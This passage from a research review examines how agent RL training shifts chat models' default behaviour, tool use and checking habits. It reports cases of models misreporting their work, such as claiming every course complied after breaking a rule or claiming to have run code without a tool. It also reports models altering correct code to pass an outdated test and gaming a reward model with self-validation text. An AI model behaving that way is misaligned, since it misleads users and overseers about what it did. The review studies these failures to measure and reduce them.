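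Models are harder to compare over several turns than on a single reply. *Reach or Solve?* (2026), which studies where the gains from agentic RL come from, points out that two checkpoints given the same task take different actions and build different histories, so they are scored from different states. The same happens in chat. If one model asks a question in its first reply, the user's second message will answer it, and the two conversations are no longer comparable. The experimenter can avoid this by giving each model the same stored history and having it write only the next reply. But this method misses any drift that builds up over several turns, and earlier replies written by another model may influence the style of the next one, so single-turn prompts are the cleaner test.

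The remaining settings need to match too. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) is a good example of this. It gave the same 10,000 forum posts to open models, by default with no system prompt, and used paired significance tests on the replies. But it compared finished models, whose training differed in many ways, and it capped replies at 300 tokens. That cap would spoil a test of length, because a 900-token answer would be cut to 300.

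Every model should be tested at the same reasoning effort, ideally at more than one level. Before RL, Reflection AI's Beam gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions it declined to answer at low effort. After RL that included a reward for admitting ignorance, it did so for 12%. Testing only at low effort would not have shown this change.

### What to measure

Each default needs its own count and prompts that give the habit a chance to appear.

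| Default | What to count | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, sentences, words per sentence | Everyday requests that state no length |
| Format | Share of replies with headings, bullets, tables or emojis | The same requests |
| Directness | Share of replies whose first sentence answers the question | Factual and advice questions |
| Hedging | Share of replies with a disclaimer or an expression of doubt, split by whether the answer was right | Questions with known answers |
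| Clarifying questions | Share of replies that ask one | Clear requests and ambiguous ones, counted separately |
| Tool use | Calls per reply | Requests that need no tool |
| Refusals | Share refused | Harmful and harmless requests, counted separately |
| Tone | Blind human preferences and ratings | Personal and open-ended requests |

Experimenters can add readability measures to assess prose style. They should choose the main measures before looking at the results. With twenty independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, on average one will look significant even if training changed nothing.

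A list like this can only catch habits that somebody thought of. The KL divergence from the starting model, this time on chat prompts, is a more general check. The experimenter samples replies from the trained model and computes

KL = average of [ln p(reply | trained model) − ln p(reply | starting model)]

A small KL rules out large changes, because the share of replies with any particular feature can't have moved by more than √(KL / 2) (Pinsker's inequality). For example, if the KL is 0.02 per reply, no feature's share has moved by more than 10 percentage points, including features nobody thought to count.

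Many training tools instead report KL per token, which can hide a visible change. Suppose training raises the chance that a reply opens with a heading from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else. The KL for that choice is 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.9), or about 0.51. Averaged over a 200-token reply, that is less than 0.003 per token, which looks negligible even though regular users would notice that five times as many replies opened with a heading.

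Averages over different kinds of context can also mislead. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) measured how far a small model drifted from its reference model when trained in a tool-using loop. The 95th percentile of the per-token change grew steadily in text that followed a tool result but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts, while the overall average stayed stable. The experiments were small, and the text-only contexts came from agent work rather than conversation, so the results are at most a hint that chat drifts less. They are a good reason to report KL separately for prompts with and without tools, and to give a high percentile beside the mean.

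### CapTrack

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) already provides a broad set of such measurements. It defines forgetting as "systematic model drift that degrades behavior and user experience", rather than as lost knowledge. None of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting it reviews measured style or tool use. *CapTrack* sorts model behavior into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do if prompted ideally, such as mathematics. WILL covers what it does by default, including refusals, response length, hedging and formatting, so almost all conversational defaults fall under it. HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, including tool calls and required output formats.

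The researchers further trained seven assistant models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on general data mixed with legal or medical data. They used two methods: supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on 28 adapted benchmarks.

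An ordinary benchmark can miss other changes in a model. After training on legal data, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4% and its verbosity by 4.3%. After SFT on the legal mixture, verbosity fell by 39% in the Gemma models and 36% in the Llama models, compared with 3% in Qwen. Use of bullets, tables and emojis fell by more than 40% in Gemma and Llama. Answers also became more uniform in length, but tool use was mostly stable.

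When Thede and colleagues matched SFT and DPO on the amount of data, the mix of subjects and the learning rate, SFT still caused an average loss of 12.7%, compared with about 2.5% for DPO. Much of the drift therefore came from the training method. They also replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general instruction data, and neither was consistently better across the measures. Someone who had trained only on the legal mixture would naturally have blamed legal text for the new terseness. Without a control branch, researchers could likewise blame agent training for changes that other training would also have caused.

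None of this was agent training. The closest was GRPO on three mid-sized models, using a learned reward model and about 41,000 legal examples. Average drift was around 4%, similar to the drift from DPO, although the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format. This figure is weak evidence of how much drift weeks of RL with tools would cause.

CapTrack counts shorter answers as forgetting, though many users would welcome them, and Thede and colleagues accept that such changes can be improvements. Its percentages are relative to the starting value, so a 5-point increase appears as a 62% rise for a habit that starts at 8% of replies, but as a 6% rise for one that starts at 80%. Its test for incomplete requests sorts replies into attempts and refusals, so anyone studying agents would have to add a separate count of clarifying questions.

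### A paired test, worked through

Suppose an experimenter gives 1,000 everyday requests to a model before and after agent training. Before training, 80 of the answers ended in a clarifying question. Afterwards 130 did. Because the requests are the same, the experimenter can look at what happened to each one. On 40 requests the model asked a question both times, and on 830 it asked neither time. On 90 it asked only after training (gained), and on 40 it asked only before (lost). Only the requests where the behaviour changed affect the difference:

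difference = (90 − 40) / 1,000 = 5 percentage points

standard error = √(90 + 40 − (90 − 40)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.13 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the increase is 5 points, plus or minus about 2.2. If the experimenter had used different requests before and after training, the margin would have been about 2.7. Pairing helps because some requests invite a question from almost any model, and comparing responses to the same request removes that variation.

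If the models sample their replies at random, some of the 130 changes would have occurred without any training. Comparing two runs of the starting model shows how many. These random changes widen the margin of error but don't bias the difference, since the gains and losses they cause should balance.

The 5 points are still only a before-and-after change. If the control branch asked questions on 110 of the same requests, agent training would account for 2 of the 5 points, and with a similar margin of error the true figure could be zero. The fair test pairs the agent branch directly with the control branch, using the same formula.

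The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of requests. Reflection AI used a related method to compare versions of Beam. It randomly resampled its test tasks 10,000 times, kept each task's results for the two models together, and recomputed the difference between the models each time. It notes that the resulting intervals don't account for variation between training runs or systematic grading errors.

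Results can vary a lot between training runs, since RL may amplify a rare habit in one run and lose it in the next. If agent training raised the rate of questions by 1, 5 and 9 points in three pairs of runs with different seeds, the average would again be 5, but the standard error across runs would be 2.3 points. With only three pairs, the 95% interval would be roughly 5 plus or minus 10. Narrowing it would take more training runs, since more requests would help little. Repeated training runs are expensive, which is probably why they are rare. Thede and colleagues ran each evaluation three times with different seeds, but that doesn't measure how much a second training run would have differed.

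### Model judges

A program can count the tables in a set of replies, but deciding whether a question was unnecessary or a tone condescending takes judgment. When there are thousands of replies, another language model usually makes those judgments, and its errors can look like effects of training.

Suppose 5% of replies from each branch contain an unnecessary question, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other replies. It will report a rate of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. That is far too high, but it doesn't harm the comparison if the error is the same for both branches. Now suppose the agent branch writes in a clipped, report-like style that leads the judge to wrongly flag 14% of the replies without an unnecessary question, instead of 10%. The reported rate for that branch is nearly 18%, so the experimenter sees a rise of almost 4 points even though both branches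 ask unnecessary questions equally often.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies from each branch, estimate the judge's error rates on each, and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested this kind of correction on chatbot comparisons with known human preferences. Raw judgments could put the models in the wrong order, and a correction based on a tenth of the human labels recovered the right order better.

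Thede and colleagues tried to limit the problem by asking their judge one narrow question at a time and never telling it which model it was grading. When they swapped in other judge models, the measured changes varied by only about 1.1 points. This suggests that the results depend little on the choice of judge, but the judges could still share a bias, which can only be detected by comparing their grades with human labels.

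While training Beam, Reflection AI recalibrated the judge it used for testing every two weeks against new human ratings. People rated answers to 200 to 300 prompts from Beam's latest checkpoints and from comparable outside models, and Reflection AI then searched for versions of the judge's instructions that agreed best with those ratings. It needed new ratings each time because training kept changing how Beam wrote, and a judge that agreed with people about earlier answers might not agree with them about later ones. The final judge matched human labels better than the human annotators matched one another. It predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model, and Beam won 56.3% when people judged.

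That is impressively close, and some of it is probably luck. If the final comparison used 300 prompts, like the larger of the fortnightly rounds, the human figure alone would have a margin of more than 5 points either way. A judge's accuracy can also vary from one model to another. *REAL* (2026) reports that its judge of generated speech predicted win rates within a point of the human figures for two systems, but missed by 14.6 and 13.4 points for two others. The judge still ranked all four systems correctly, but its predicted win rates for the extreme ones were too close to the middle. An overall win rate can also hide a change in behaviour, because Beam could have kept its 56% while asking twice as many questions if something else about its answers had improved.

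## Which skills carry over from agent training to other tasks

Researchers have measured how agent training affects other skills far more often than how it affects chat. They usually train a model on one kind of work and then count how many tasks of another kind it completes. Some experiments found gains on work very unlike the training tasks, while others found losses.

### From office work to software

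In August 2026, Surge AI, a company that builds training environments for agents, reported a striking gain from training an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 long office-type tasks (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*). The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and file management, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 turns of tool calls, and a program then checked the resulting files against a list of criteria.

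The starting model rarely completed these tasks, which left RL with little success to reinforce. The team therefore began with SFT on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6, and then ran RL on the same 363 tasks. On 40 office tasks kept out of training, the success rate rose from 10% to 27.5%. It also rose on five outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Before | After | Change (points) |
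|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with a simulated user | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calling | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in code repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

These gains are not equally reliable. On the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, a gain of 5.8 points means about 42 more tasks solved, and the 95% margin is only about 4 points either way, even without pairing results by task. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so its gain is only two or three tasks and could easily be chance. Toolathlon shows the largest gain but is closest to the training, because the team reused some of its tool servers and looked at its leaderboard when choosing the two models, though they kept all the benchmarks' tasks and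 graders out of training.

A second paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), also reports the 5.8-point gain. It has the same four authors, base model, split of 363 and 40 tasks, and 3,000 Kimi attempts, and its scores are identical on every benchmark the papers share. Both papers almost certainly describe the same training run, so they count as one piece of evidence.

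Ritchie and colleagues describe the reward as the share of criteria that an attempt met, but Mehta and colleagues add that attempts meeting fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. An attempt that met one criterion in ten could therefore earn 0.40 instead of 0.10. Some of the improvement may come from this direct encouragement to keep working and submit something, but the team did not test this by training a version without the extra credit.

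Surge AI had reported similar gains in February. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), the company trained GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support organisation, and the model's scores on three outside tool-use tests rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. This was a separate training run with a different model, but the team was not independent.

### Goal-directed execution

Ritchie and colleagues think that long tasks teach "goal-directed execution", their term for staying on track through work with many nested parts. They divide it into four behaviours: choosing the right immediate goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, still following the original requirements while fixing local problems, and checking results against the environment.

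One office task required a course schedule with only second-year courses. The starting model noted the rule and that STAT1010 broke it. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added STAT1010 anyway and reported that every course complied. The trained model kept to the rule and moved a different course. Similarly, in a software task, the starting model wrote correct code but then changed it to pass an outdated test that checked for the old behaviour, while the trained model left its correct code alone.

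These cases come from 103 tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model passed. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for the point where each failed attempt went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the logs. The researchers chose only tasks with this outcome, so the trained model did better in every pair, and they excluded any tasks that only the starting model passed. The cases show what improvement looked like, but not how common each behaviour was.

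Statistics on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid that problem. After training on office work, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. Its average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112, and it reread less material. The increase in testing occurred even though no part of the reward required software tests. It is the most relevant of these changes to chat because it is a change in habit as well as in skill.

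Ritchie and colleagues hypothesize that long tasks caused these gains. They didn't vary the features they consider important, such as long chains of dependent steps, while keeping everything else fixed. They also didn't train a comparison model on an equal amount of software work. Greater persistence or better instruction following could explain part of the gain, and the model may have picked up some of its working habits from Kimi K2.6 during SFT. The researchers also refined their four categories while reading the cases, so the same cases can't independently confirm the categories.

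### Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes Amazon's recipe for post-training GLM-4.5-Air-Base in eight stages. The team tested the model before and after each stage, which makes it easier to see what a single stage of RL did.

The first agent stage trained the model in general tool use on about 2,000 synthetic tasks, in environments where the agent could, for example, create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. A program checked the environment's final state and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Success rose by 7.8 points to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, a test with real tool servers, and by 9.8 points to 83.8% on the retail part of τ²-Bench.

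The team also used four tests to check for damage. Scores rose by 0.5 points on AIME 26 (a mathematics competition), 1.4 on IFEval (following explicit instructions), 3.0 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 2.2 on LiveCodeBench (programming). The coding-agent stage that followed lowered the IFEval and AIME scores by half a point or less and raised the LiveCodeBench score again.

The evidence is too weak to say that tool training made the model better at science, because AIME has only 30 problems and the recipe gives two GPQA scores for the same checkpoint that differ by 2.3 points. But the results show that a stage of agent RL can raise tool-use scores a lot without visibly lowering scores on these tests. They don't isolate the effect of agent training as a whole, because nearly 46% of the model's earlier SFT examples were already agent work.

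SFT on agent data seems riskier for other skills than RL. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), imitating agent data cut a model's GPQA score by 6.9 points, while a version trained with RL after imitation roughly kept the original model's scores. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) compared several agent datasets by fine-tuning the same small Qwen model on each. Most datasets improved reasoning, but all lowered scores on two knowledge tests. This fits the earlier finding that RL tends to keep a model closer to its original behaviour than SFT does.

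### When practice in one environment hurts another

Surge AI and Amazon both trained on varied tasks. Training in a single environment can make a model perform worse in others, as Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop (a simulated online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (a simulated household) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

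The original model hardly ever succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the team prepared two better starting points. One had a short round of RL in WebShop. The other then had SFT on examples from every environment except Sokoban. The results from the second starting point were:

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change there (points) | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
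| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All twelve scores summarized in the last column fell. The two environments that lowered scores the least combine long descriptions of the current state with long attempts, properties that Liu and colleagues call state information richness and planning complexity. Realism mattered less, since an abstract puzzle lowered scores less than a simulated household did.

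A simpler possible explanation for the results in the table is that a model loses more elsewhere the more it learns in one place. To test this, the team kept training in Sokoban until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, but it was still smaller than the loss after training in ALFWorld.

Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, so Liu and colleagues also changed the richness directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in about half of the training attempts. This raised 11 of 15 scores in unseen environments. After WebShop training, for instance, success in ALFWorld was 25.8% with the added details and 17.0% without them, while the gain in WebShop hardly changed. This is better evidence that richness matters, but nobody ran a similar test for planning complexity.

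Step-by-step thinking made a larger difference in some cases. After ALFWorld training, the model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned before acting, and on 1.0% when it trained and acted without reasoning. From the other starting point, turning thinking off slightly improved performance in ALFWorld, so a developer who tested only there might have removed it. However, models trained in WebShop did better at Sokoban without thinking.

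The SFT warm-up reduced the loss of WebShop performance but increased the loss on Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover. After Sokoban training, WebShop success fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with the warm-up and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. After WebShop training, Sokoban success fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the warm-up and stayed at about 12.5% without it.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports milder results with two small Qwen models and five environments. Training raised success in the practised environment by 15 to 79 points, and the average change in other environments ranged from −3 to +7 points. Some individual scores fell much further. Training the bigger model in BabyAI, a grid world, cut its WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%.

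The two studies got opposite results even for the same pair of environments. ALFWorld training raised WebShop success by about 6 points in the bigger Qwen model and lowered it by about 8 points in Llama. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues had already given Llama some WebShop practice, so it had recently learned skills that it could lose. Xi and colleagues also found that training in several environments, mixed or one after another, gave better-balanced performance overall. Surge AI's experience is consistent with this. Further passes over its 363 tasks made the model worse, and the team suspects that more varied tasks would have helped more.

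### From mathematics to other subjects

A skill can also carry over because the same tool is useful in many subjects. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. They tested the models on three sets of broader questions, mostly in science and other academic subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2%, compared with 44.7% for the standard chat version without tools. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62.0% and 51.8%.

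Access to the tool alone doesn't explain the gain. When Chen and colleagues gave the smaller chat model the code tool without any RL, its average fell to 38.7%. However, they trained from the base model and compared the result with the chat version, so the comparison doesn't show the same model before and after training.

The model's habits with the code tool also carried over to other subjects, at least when the tool was available and the question had a definite answer. During training on mathematics, the average number of turns per problem rose from 1.6 to 4, and the model wrote less text. Both changes also appeared on questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy.

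RL on mathematics does not always help in other fields. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during more conventional RL on mathematics and found gains in related tasks but small losses elsewhere, and the gap widened as training went on. Chen and colleagues argue that learning to use a tool transfers better than learning a subject. The difference between the two studies' results fits that view, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test it.

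### What task scores miss

All these experiments measure whether the model got the task right. Even IFEval consists of about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. It doesn't measure how a model converses by default, so a model could become colder, wordier or more prone to needless questions in ordinary chat without scoring lower.

In Rufus-Air, for example, Chang and colleagues observed that final replies grew longer over SFT and RL with outcome rewards without becoming correspondingly more useful. No stage up to that point explicitly checked final replies for harmful or incoherent content. The team therefore added a last stage of RL, with a reward model and a length penalty, to make replies concise, helpful and harmless.

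Just before the last training stage, the model won only 38.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test, although it had scored about 96% on IFEval, an instruction-following test, one stage earlier. The last stage raised its creative-writing win rate to 53.0%. The team published no creative-writing result from before the agent stages, so it is unclear whether agent training caused the low score.

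## Checking and tool use in turns that need neither

After training on office work, Surge AI's model ran formal tests in nearly twice as many of its software attempts as before. Testing catches bugs in code, but in ordinary chat the same habit could lead a model to search the web for the capital of France or double-check simple arithmetic at length. A different fault is claiming to have used a tool when no suitable one is available.

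### Why the reward favours one more check

Whether a tool call is worth making depends on how much it improves the answer and what it costs. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express this as a condition. If a correct answer earns R and the reward charges λ per unit of cost, a call pays when

chance of being right with the tool − chance without it > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

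If the reward depends only on the final answer, λ = 0 and the right-hand side is zero. A tool call then raises the expected reward even if it makes a correct answer only 0.01 percentage points more likely.

The same goes for rechecking. Suppose an agent's first draft is wrong 40% of the time and each check catches half of the remaining errors. The first check adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, the second adds 10, and the tenth adds about 0.04. Even the tenth raises the expected reward, so the agent does better to keep checking until it runs out of turns.

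GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when every attempt succeeds, so training on easy tasks doesn't correct the habit of making needless tool calls. The model therefore learns how often to call a tool from tasks that are hard for it, and may call tools just as often on easy ones.

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using SFT and then RL with a reward for correct answers only. During RL, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per competition problem to 6.8. The researchers then continued training with a new reward, in which a correct answer earned 1 minus 0.05 per call and a wrong answer earned −1. If the model is right 90% of the time without the tool, making one call increases its expected reward only if the call raises its accuracy above about 92.3%. If it is right more than 97.5% of the time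 without the tool, no call can increase its expected reward.

The table gives accuracy, with rounds of tool calls per problem in brackets:

| Model and test | Original model | Reward for correctness only | With a cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, grade-school problems | 60.7% (1.5) | 92.3% (2.2) | 92.4% (0.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10.4% (1.4) | 40.0% (4.5) | 35.8% (2.3) |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 2.9% (1.5) | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) |
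| 32B, grade-school problems | 91.4% (1.0) | 94.1% (0.5) | 94.9% (0.1) |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 15.0% (1.4) | 54.7% (4.1) | 53.3% (1.7) |

On grade-school problems, the small penalty removed most of the calls without lowering accuracy, so almost all of those calls were unnecessary. But even when trained for correctness alone, the larger model made fewer calls on these problems and about three times as many on AIME 2025. Outcome rewards evidently don't always increase tool use on easy questions, and a more capable model may learn to distinguish easy problems from hard ones. These results all come from mathematics with a code tool, which is still fairly different from chat.

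A developer can also reward only the tool calls that supply evidence the answer needs. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) tried this with an agent that works on images and text. Calls that duplicated earlier evidence fell from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%, but choosing the wrong tool remained the most common failure.

### Calling a tool for something the model knows

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 750 tasks that most models can solve unaided, such as predicting what a one-line program prints. The models had tools but no instructions about when to use them. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on these tasks and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, or nearly two per task.

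Sun and colleagues also had each model answer without tools to find out which tasks it needed them for. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations just before it began to write. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier told them apart between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. The models therefore already contain most of the information they need to decide well, but still make unnecessary calls. If so, reducing these calls shouldn't require teaching a model anything new about the limits of its knowledge.

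More recent models also choose badly when to search the web. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered once without web search, once with a compulsory search, and once with a free choice. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without search, 0.86 with compulsory search, and 0.85 when it chose for itself and searched 32% of the time. Picking the better of the compulsory and no-search answers for each entity would have given 0.94, with searches for 39%. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong entities. The real gap is probably smaller, because one answer is sometimes better than the other by chance, and picking in hindsight takes advantage of that.

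The other models ranged from Mistral Small 3.1, which never searched, to Llama 3.2 3B, which always did. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found similarly large errors in separate tests. The models wrongly decided whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of questions about common misconceptions, depending on the model. These figures count missed calls as well as needless ones.

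An unnecessary tool can do harm even when the model doesn't call it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, first with no tool and then with one that was related but useless for the question. A model might have a currency converter, for example, when the question was what the euro's currency code is. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The models reacted very differently:

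| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, useless tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could answer. Grok made needless calls on about one question in six but still got every answer right, so those calls only wasted time and money. A test that counted only needless calls would rate Flash-Lite above Grok, even though Grok served the user better.

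After using the tool properly for an earlier question in the same conversation, models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but they newly lost 232 others. This makes it hard to predict how a chat will go once it has involved a tool.

These comparisons show that models often handle tools badly on easy questions, but they can't show that agent training is responsible, because they compare finished models. *Yuvion LLM* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does describe one model, a content-moderation model from Alibaba, before and after agent RL, and gives two examples of its behaviour. In one, the model was asked which Vietnamese professor had explained the case of two monks said to have been meditating for over 400 years. Before agent RL, it replied that it could not identify the professor from the available search results. Afterwards, it broke the question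 into smaller searches, identified the pagoda that held the monks' embalmed bodies, and then found the professor's name.

The other example was a trademark complaint. The rules required an image check if the trademark didn't appear in the product's text. Before RL, the model skipped the image tool and approved the case based on its own reading of the text. After RL, it ran the tool on the product photos before deciding. Ma and colleagues conclude that the trained model treats search as its main way of reasoning about open questions, whereas the earlier model gave up on them.

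Both examples were chosen to illustrate an improvement, and both tasks needed a tool, so they don't show whether Yuvion would also search for something it already knew. Its reward did little to discourage such searches. Besides scoring the final answer, the search reward penalised malformed calls, dead links and queries that returned nothing, but not successful searches for well-known facts.

### Checking trivial answers at length

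Checking can also make an answer worse, because the model may replace something correct. If a draft is wrong with probability e, a check corrects a share c of wrong drafts, and it spoils a share s of right ones, then

change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × s

Suppose a check corrects 50% of wrong answers (c) and spoils 2% of right ones (s). On a hard task where the first answer is wrong 40% of the time (e), checking raises accuracy by about 19 percentage points. On an easy question where e is 1%, it lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points. An agent trained mostly on hard tasks would be right to check every time, but the same policy would make its answers to easy questions in chat slightly less accurate and make the user wait.

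Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured how additional searches affect accuracy and cost. They used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. When they allowed OpenAI's o4-mini more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off, while costs kept rising up to the limit of 19 searches.

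Longer reasoning helped even less. o4-mini answered 74.1% of answerable questions correctly at low reasoning effort and 74.6% at high effort, a difference of about three questions that could easily be chance. The cost per correct response, which includes the text the model reads and writes plus a charge for each search, nearly tripled. These questions are harder than much of everyday chat, so extra checking probably improves chat answers even less.

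Long-winded checking in a chat reply may also come from chat training. While training Beam to chat, Reflection AI added a grader that penalised unnecessary content, including passages in which the model validated its own answer. The company describes such passages as a way of gaming the reward model that scored helpfulness. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound carefully checked, chat training can produce this checking without any agent training.

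Longer reasoning can also lead a model to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have said "I don't know." Without a tool to look up an obscure date, a model that doesn't know the date can't find it by thinking longer, but it may arrive at a plausible guess. Of the questions declined at low effort in Beam, the share answered incorrectly at high effort fell from 41% to 12% over the course of RL.

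Reflection AI attributes the change to what it calls knowledge-calibration training, which made up about 3% of the RL mixture. In this training, the model answered short factual questions from memory. The questions were generated from Beam's pretraining documents. A correct answer scored 1, declining scored 0.5, and a wrong answer scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than declining only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. If declining had scored 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right would have had a higher expected score than declining.

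At first the model hardly ever declined to answer, so RL had almost no such responses to reinforce. Reflection AI therefore began with SFT on examples, about two-thirds of which were responses declining to answer. The company took the examples from an earlier Beam model's attempts, choosing questions that this model had mostly declined and never answered correctly. Examples from a different model would have taught Beam to decline questions that the other model couldn't answer. For RL, the company kept only questions on which attempts earned different rewards.

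The training reduced wrong answers without adding to what Beam knew, and accuracy on questions it already knew stayed roughly stable. The fall in wrong answers at high effort also reflects the rest of the RL run, since Reflection AI doesn't report a run without this component. Still, the result shows that extensive agent training doesn't have to make a model more likely to guess when it thinks for longer, if some of the training rewards it for stopping.

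### Claiming to have used a tool that was not there

In 2025 the research organisation Transluce investigated cases in which OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code although it had no tool to do so. A made-up result of this kind is worse than an ordinary guess because the claim to have run code gives the user a reason to trust it.

There is controlled evidence that training for tool use can cause this. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built requests around 296 tools, such as a request for the current time in a small town, and made sure that nobody could fulfil them without the right tool. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with no tools at all, and again with a single irrelevant one. A response counted as a hallucination if the model made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one. They then trained the model with RL on tool-use tasks and tested it again:

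| Model | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Score on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with reasoning before each action | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell by only 2.6 points, so a general decline in its ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the change. RL on grade-school mathematics without tools also raised the hallucination rates.

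Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main driver, because the version without a reasoning step changed much less. But that version also learned much less of the task, scoring 0.28. A fairer comparison would stop training the reasoning version at the same score. The experiment better supports the broader point that a small model can get better at using tools and, in the same run, much worse at indicating that it has none. Every training task called for a tool, so the model never got a reward for responding that it lacked one.

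Later models do better on the simplest version of the test, in which no tools are available. Qwen3-32B hallucinated on 5.1% of these requests with its reasoning mode off and 8.8% with it on. When an irrelevant tool was available, the rates were 46.6% and 50.7%. The problem therefore shrank a lot in plain chat, but not in products that attach a tool to every conversation.

Reflection AI tried to keep the fault out of Beam's SFT data by removing example responses in which the model lacked the live data or tool that a request needed and guessed instead of acknowledging the gap. It gives no figures for the filter's effect. This may not have worked, because Engels and Nanda found that deleting the examples that show a trait often fails to remove the trait. The filter also covers only SFT, so later RL that rewards only success could bring the fault back.

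### When a lookup replaces a guess

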